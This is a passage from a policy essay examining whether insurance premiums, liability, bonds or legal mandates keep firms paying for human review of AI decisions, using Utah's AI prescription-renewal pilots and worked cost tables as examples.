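The arrangement is a weak test of the argument about insurance, though. The office doesn't set a minimum amount of cover in its published answers, and a company that insures itself has no more at stake than before. The office also doesn't link the price of cover to how much the physicians review. A company can reduce review if its physicians agree with the AI often enough. Legion Health, which renews psychiatric medicines, needs more than 98% agreement on its first 250 requests and more than 99% on the next 1,000, according to the Utah Office of AI Policy.

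High agreement can mean that the AI is good or that the physicians have stopped looking closely. A physician who approves everything would produce 100% agreement, which would bring her own job to an end sooner. The samples are also small. If one renewal in 1,000 contains an error that could seriously hurt someone, the first 250 have a 78% chance of containing no such error, and all 1,250 have a 29% chance.

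The early results were reassuring but limited. About three months after Doctronic's launch, the Utah Office of AI Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported no serious incidents. When physicians disagreed with the AI, the company rated the risk as minor to moderate. Outside testers who deliberately attacked the system found possible weaknesses. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) urged the state to suspend the pilot at once, partly because nobody had consulted the board before it began. The Utah Department of Commerce (2026) replied that a physician was still reviewing every refill. Public Citizen (2026), a consumer group, objected that review would later become "episodic rather than continuous".

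A physician's name stays on every prescription even after she stops checking each one, so an insurer that read only the prescriptions could not tell whether a doctor had checked them. Doctronic's agreement foresees a physician who has no direct contact with the patient and serves only as the named prescriber. The state promises not to discipline her for this under several licensing rules. That promise is hard to reconcile with the office's general assurance that the licensing standards for responsible clinicians are "untouched". It is fair to a physician who never saw the case, though, and patients can still sue.

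Insurers could copy one feature of the pilots. For newer pilots such as Nolla's, the office requires a company to report a severe adverse event or critical failure within 24 hours, and physicians then go back to reviewing everything. An insurer could similarly charge the higher rate as soon as review falls below an agreed level, without waiting for the policy to expire.

### Whether the discount covers the reviewers' pay

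In the running example, a firm with $20 million in assets could do $100 million of harm. Review costs $1 million a year and cuts the yearly chance of an accident from 2% to 0.5%. The table compares two such firms, one with review and one without, under the measures from earlier sections.

| Measure | Yearly cost to the firm with review | Yearly cost to the firm without review | Advantage of keeping review |
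|---|---|---|---|
| None | $1.10 million | $0.40 million | −$0.70 million |
| Double liability, with 52% collected | $1.15 million | $0.61 million | −$0.54 million |
| A further $50 million of the owners' cash as a bond | $1.35 million | $1.40 million | $0.05 million |
| $80 million of insurance, and the insurer sees care | $1.50 million | $2.00 million | $0.50 million |
| The same, but the discount can't exceed 40% | $2.06 million | $2.00 million | −$0.06 million |
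| $80 million of insurance, and the insurer can't see care | $2.70 million | $2.00 million | −$0.70 million |
| The insurer sees care, but the system is equally safe without review | $1.50 million | $0.50 million | −$1.00 million |

(The figures for the bond leave out the cost of tying up the cash, which is the same for both firms. The last row assumes a 0.5% chance of an accident with or without review.)

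The careful firm comes out ahead only with the cash bond, and then barely, or with an insurer that can see its care and price it in full. Real insurers may not offer a large enough discount. Trout and colleagues report that nuclear insurers have varied premiums by up to about 40% after engineering inspections, and that cyber insurers give discounts of up to 25%. The firm in the example needs a discount of $700,000 on a $1.6 million premium, or 44%. At 40% it would be $60,000 a year better off without its reviewers, and at 25% it would be $300,000 better off. A larger discount might be possible for AI, because nuclear plants follow strict safety rules and the worst may not be four times as dangerous as the best. But insurers would have to trust their measurements of oversight more than cyber insurers have trusted their measurements of security.

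The calculation changes when a system makes many small decisions. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) reports that Nolla's service starts at $4.99 a month. Suppose a physician's check costs $10, about two months of that revenue, and prevents a 1-in-10,000 chance that an acne cream causes a $20,000 injury. The check would lower a fair premium by only $2, so the company would drop it, and would be right to. But Doctronic's list also includes blood thinners. If a $10 check on one of those prevents a 1-in-5,000 chance of $200,000 of harm, it would lower a fair premium by $40, and the company would keep it.

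This would work only if the insurer priced the two medicines separately. With one rate for the whole company, dropping the physicians would save the same amount on both. The physicians also cost more than a manager looking only at the total would infer from the premium for either kind of patient.

### How long careless firms last

Liability after an accident can work quickly if managers think ahead, because a chief executive who expects to lose money in a failure may keep human reviewers from the start. But if managers are overconfident or don't expect to still be at the firm when an accident happens, liability works only by removing firms that have already failed.

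Business failures would remove careless firms slowly. If 2% of them fail each year, half are still in business after about 34 years. Careful firms, failing at 0.5% a year, would take about 138 years to fall by half, but this difference hardly matters to a customer choosing between the two kinds of firm this year.

Careless firms can also grow by reinvesting what they save on review. Suppose two groups of firms start with the same assets, and each firm without review saves and reinvests $1 million a year, or 5% of its assets. Its savings stay at 5% of assets as it grows, while the careful firms stay the same size. After 20 years, a third of the careless firms have failed, compared with a tenth of the careful ones. The careless group still owns about two-thirds of the two groups' combined assets because its surviving firms have grown.

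Making shareholders pay more after each failure would not change this by itself. Somebody has to act on the threat in advance.

Firms pay insurance premiums every year, so premiums affect a firm even if its managers never think about accidents. If each careless firm pays $1.2 million more for insurance and saves $1 million on review, it falls behind careful firms by 1% of its assets a year. After 20 years, the careless group owns about 38% of the combined assets instead of two-thirds. The decline is slow, but it starts immediately and favours firms that keep human oversight.

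Insurance and bond requirements can also take effect when a firm enters the market. Texas oil firms began leaving as soon as they had to post bonds, and Utah's companies need cover before they treat anyone. This timing matters where a failed company is easy to replace, because the founders of a bankrupt AI contractor could rent computers and continue the same practice under another name.

### Rivals outside the rule

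Some firms will want to insure themselves, as Utah and California allow. A very rich company that does so still bears the cost of its accidents. If it has $500 billion and causes a $100 million accident, it pays for all of it. Human review saves that company $1.5 million a year in expected losses and costs $1 million, so the company has the same financial incentive to keep review that a well-informed insurer would give the small firm.

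Self-insurance lets a company avoid the full cost of a failure if the business that runs the system has little money and its parent isn't liable, or if the harm exceeds the assets of even a very large company. It also leaves decisions about oversight with managers who may be overconfident. Trout's ban on insuring through a subsidiary would reduce this problem.

Compulsory insurance may also favour large firms over small ones, whatever their oversight. In the table, the small careful firm pays a premium of $400,000, equal to its expected claims. If its insurer had to charge six times that, as in the earlier example where every customer depended on one model, the premium would be $2.4 million and the firm's yearly costs would be $3.5 million. A large firm that insured itself and had no reviewers would expect to lose $2 million a year, so the careful firm could lose its customers to a careless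 rival because of its insurer's markup.

Foreign rivals are easier to regulate when their systems operate inside the country. California can apply its insurance rule to any company that tests a car on its roads. Local courts also have authority over a hospital that uses a foreign triage program, which is a good reason to make deployers carry the insurance. The law can do little for a domestic firm that competes abroad. In the example, a domestic firm that pays for both insurance and review has costs of $1.5 million a year, against $400,000 for a foreign rival that has neither. Governments would need to agree on similar rules, or let firms drop the cover for work they do abroad.

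This argument mostly doesn't apply to governments. An agency that replaces its caseworkers with an automated system doesn't compete for customers, so a more careful agency can't drive it out of business, and it pays its damages from taxes. In the United States, people can sue the federal government only where it has agreed to let them, and it has not agreed to pay for what its forces do in wartime combat.

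Competition between armed forces works against oversight. If a commander believes that the enemy's drones react faster because nobody approves each shot, she has a strong reason to stop requiring approval for her own drones' shots. No insurer charges her more for doing so, so orders, laws or treaties will have to keep people in control of weapons.

### Harm that leads to no claim

Insurers base premiums on what they expect to pay out, so premiums don't reflect harms for which courts award no damages. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues expect firms with strict oversight to fall behind. They worry less about accidents than about people gradually losing influence over institutions that no longer depend on them.

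Suppose 1,000 hospitals replace their triage nurses with a program that is just as safe. No patient is worse off, nobody sues, and an accurate premium rewards each hospital for the change. Ten years later, few nurses remember how to do the job. The hospitals can't easily refuse an update or change supplier, and if the program starts to favour the wrong patients, there may be nobody left who would notice. No hospital is liable for its small share of this problem.

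An insurer that covered all 1,000 hospitals would care about part of this problem, because if the program failed, there would be no nurses to take over and claims would be larger. But insurers may exclude failures that affect many hospitals at once, and no policy covers the loss of human control over a system that still works.

Insurance could even speed up the move away from human oversight. Trout and colleagues cite a survey in which about 60% of business leaders said they had slowed their use of AI because they feared errors and malfunctions. One aim of AI insurance is to give such companies the confidence to go ahead. Well-priced cover will reduce the number of accidents per system, but companies may run many more systems with fewer people watching them.

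### A legal duty to keep people in charge

A government that wants human oversight for its own sake can require it. A 2024 California law requires a qualified clinician to review health insurers' decisions about whether care is medically necessary, so software can't decide alone. This requirement applies regardless of what a wrong refusal would cost the insurer in court.

A duty to employ human reviewers can cover firms and harms that insurance premiums miss. It can apply to a large self-insured firm or, if lawmakers choose, to a public agency, and it takes effect before any accident. If every competitor has to employ reviewers, none can undercut the others by dismissing theirs, at least within the same country.

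A law requiring human oversight doesn't make nominal oversight easier to detect. A health insurer can obey the letter of such a law by giving clinicians a few seconds to review each case. An inspector has to look for the same things as a liability underwriter, but has less to lose by missing them, because the underwriter's company has to pay the claims. The underwriter's advantage is modest when accidents are rare, because her company may go years without learning that it was fooled.

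The main drawback of a duty is that it can outlast its usefulness. A law requiring a driver in every taxi would have stopped Waymo from running driverless cars, and, going by the claims figures, more people would have been hurt. In the last row of the table, a duty to keep human review would cost the firm $1 million a year and prevent nothing. A premium adjusts when the evidence changes, but a legislature may take years to amend a law, especially if the people whose jobs depend on it object.

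Utah tries to avoid this by requiring full review at first and relaxing the requirement in stages as results come in. This approach would be more convincing if the state relied less on agreement between physicians and the AI, and also tested whether the physicians caught planted errors. If a company's physicians missed them, that would show only that its review was poor, which is no reason to let the AI work alone.

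The two approaches can also be combined. A law could require that somebody always has the information and authority to stop a system, and that enough people keep the skills to do its job if it fails. Insurers' premiums could then determine how many of the system's individual decisions are worth checking. A robotaxi company could remove its drivers but would still need trained people on duty who could halt the fleet.
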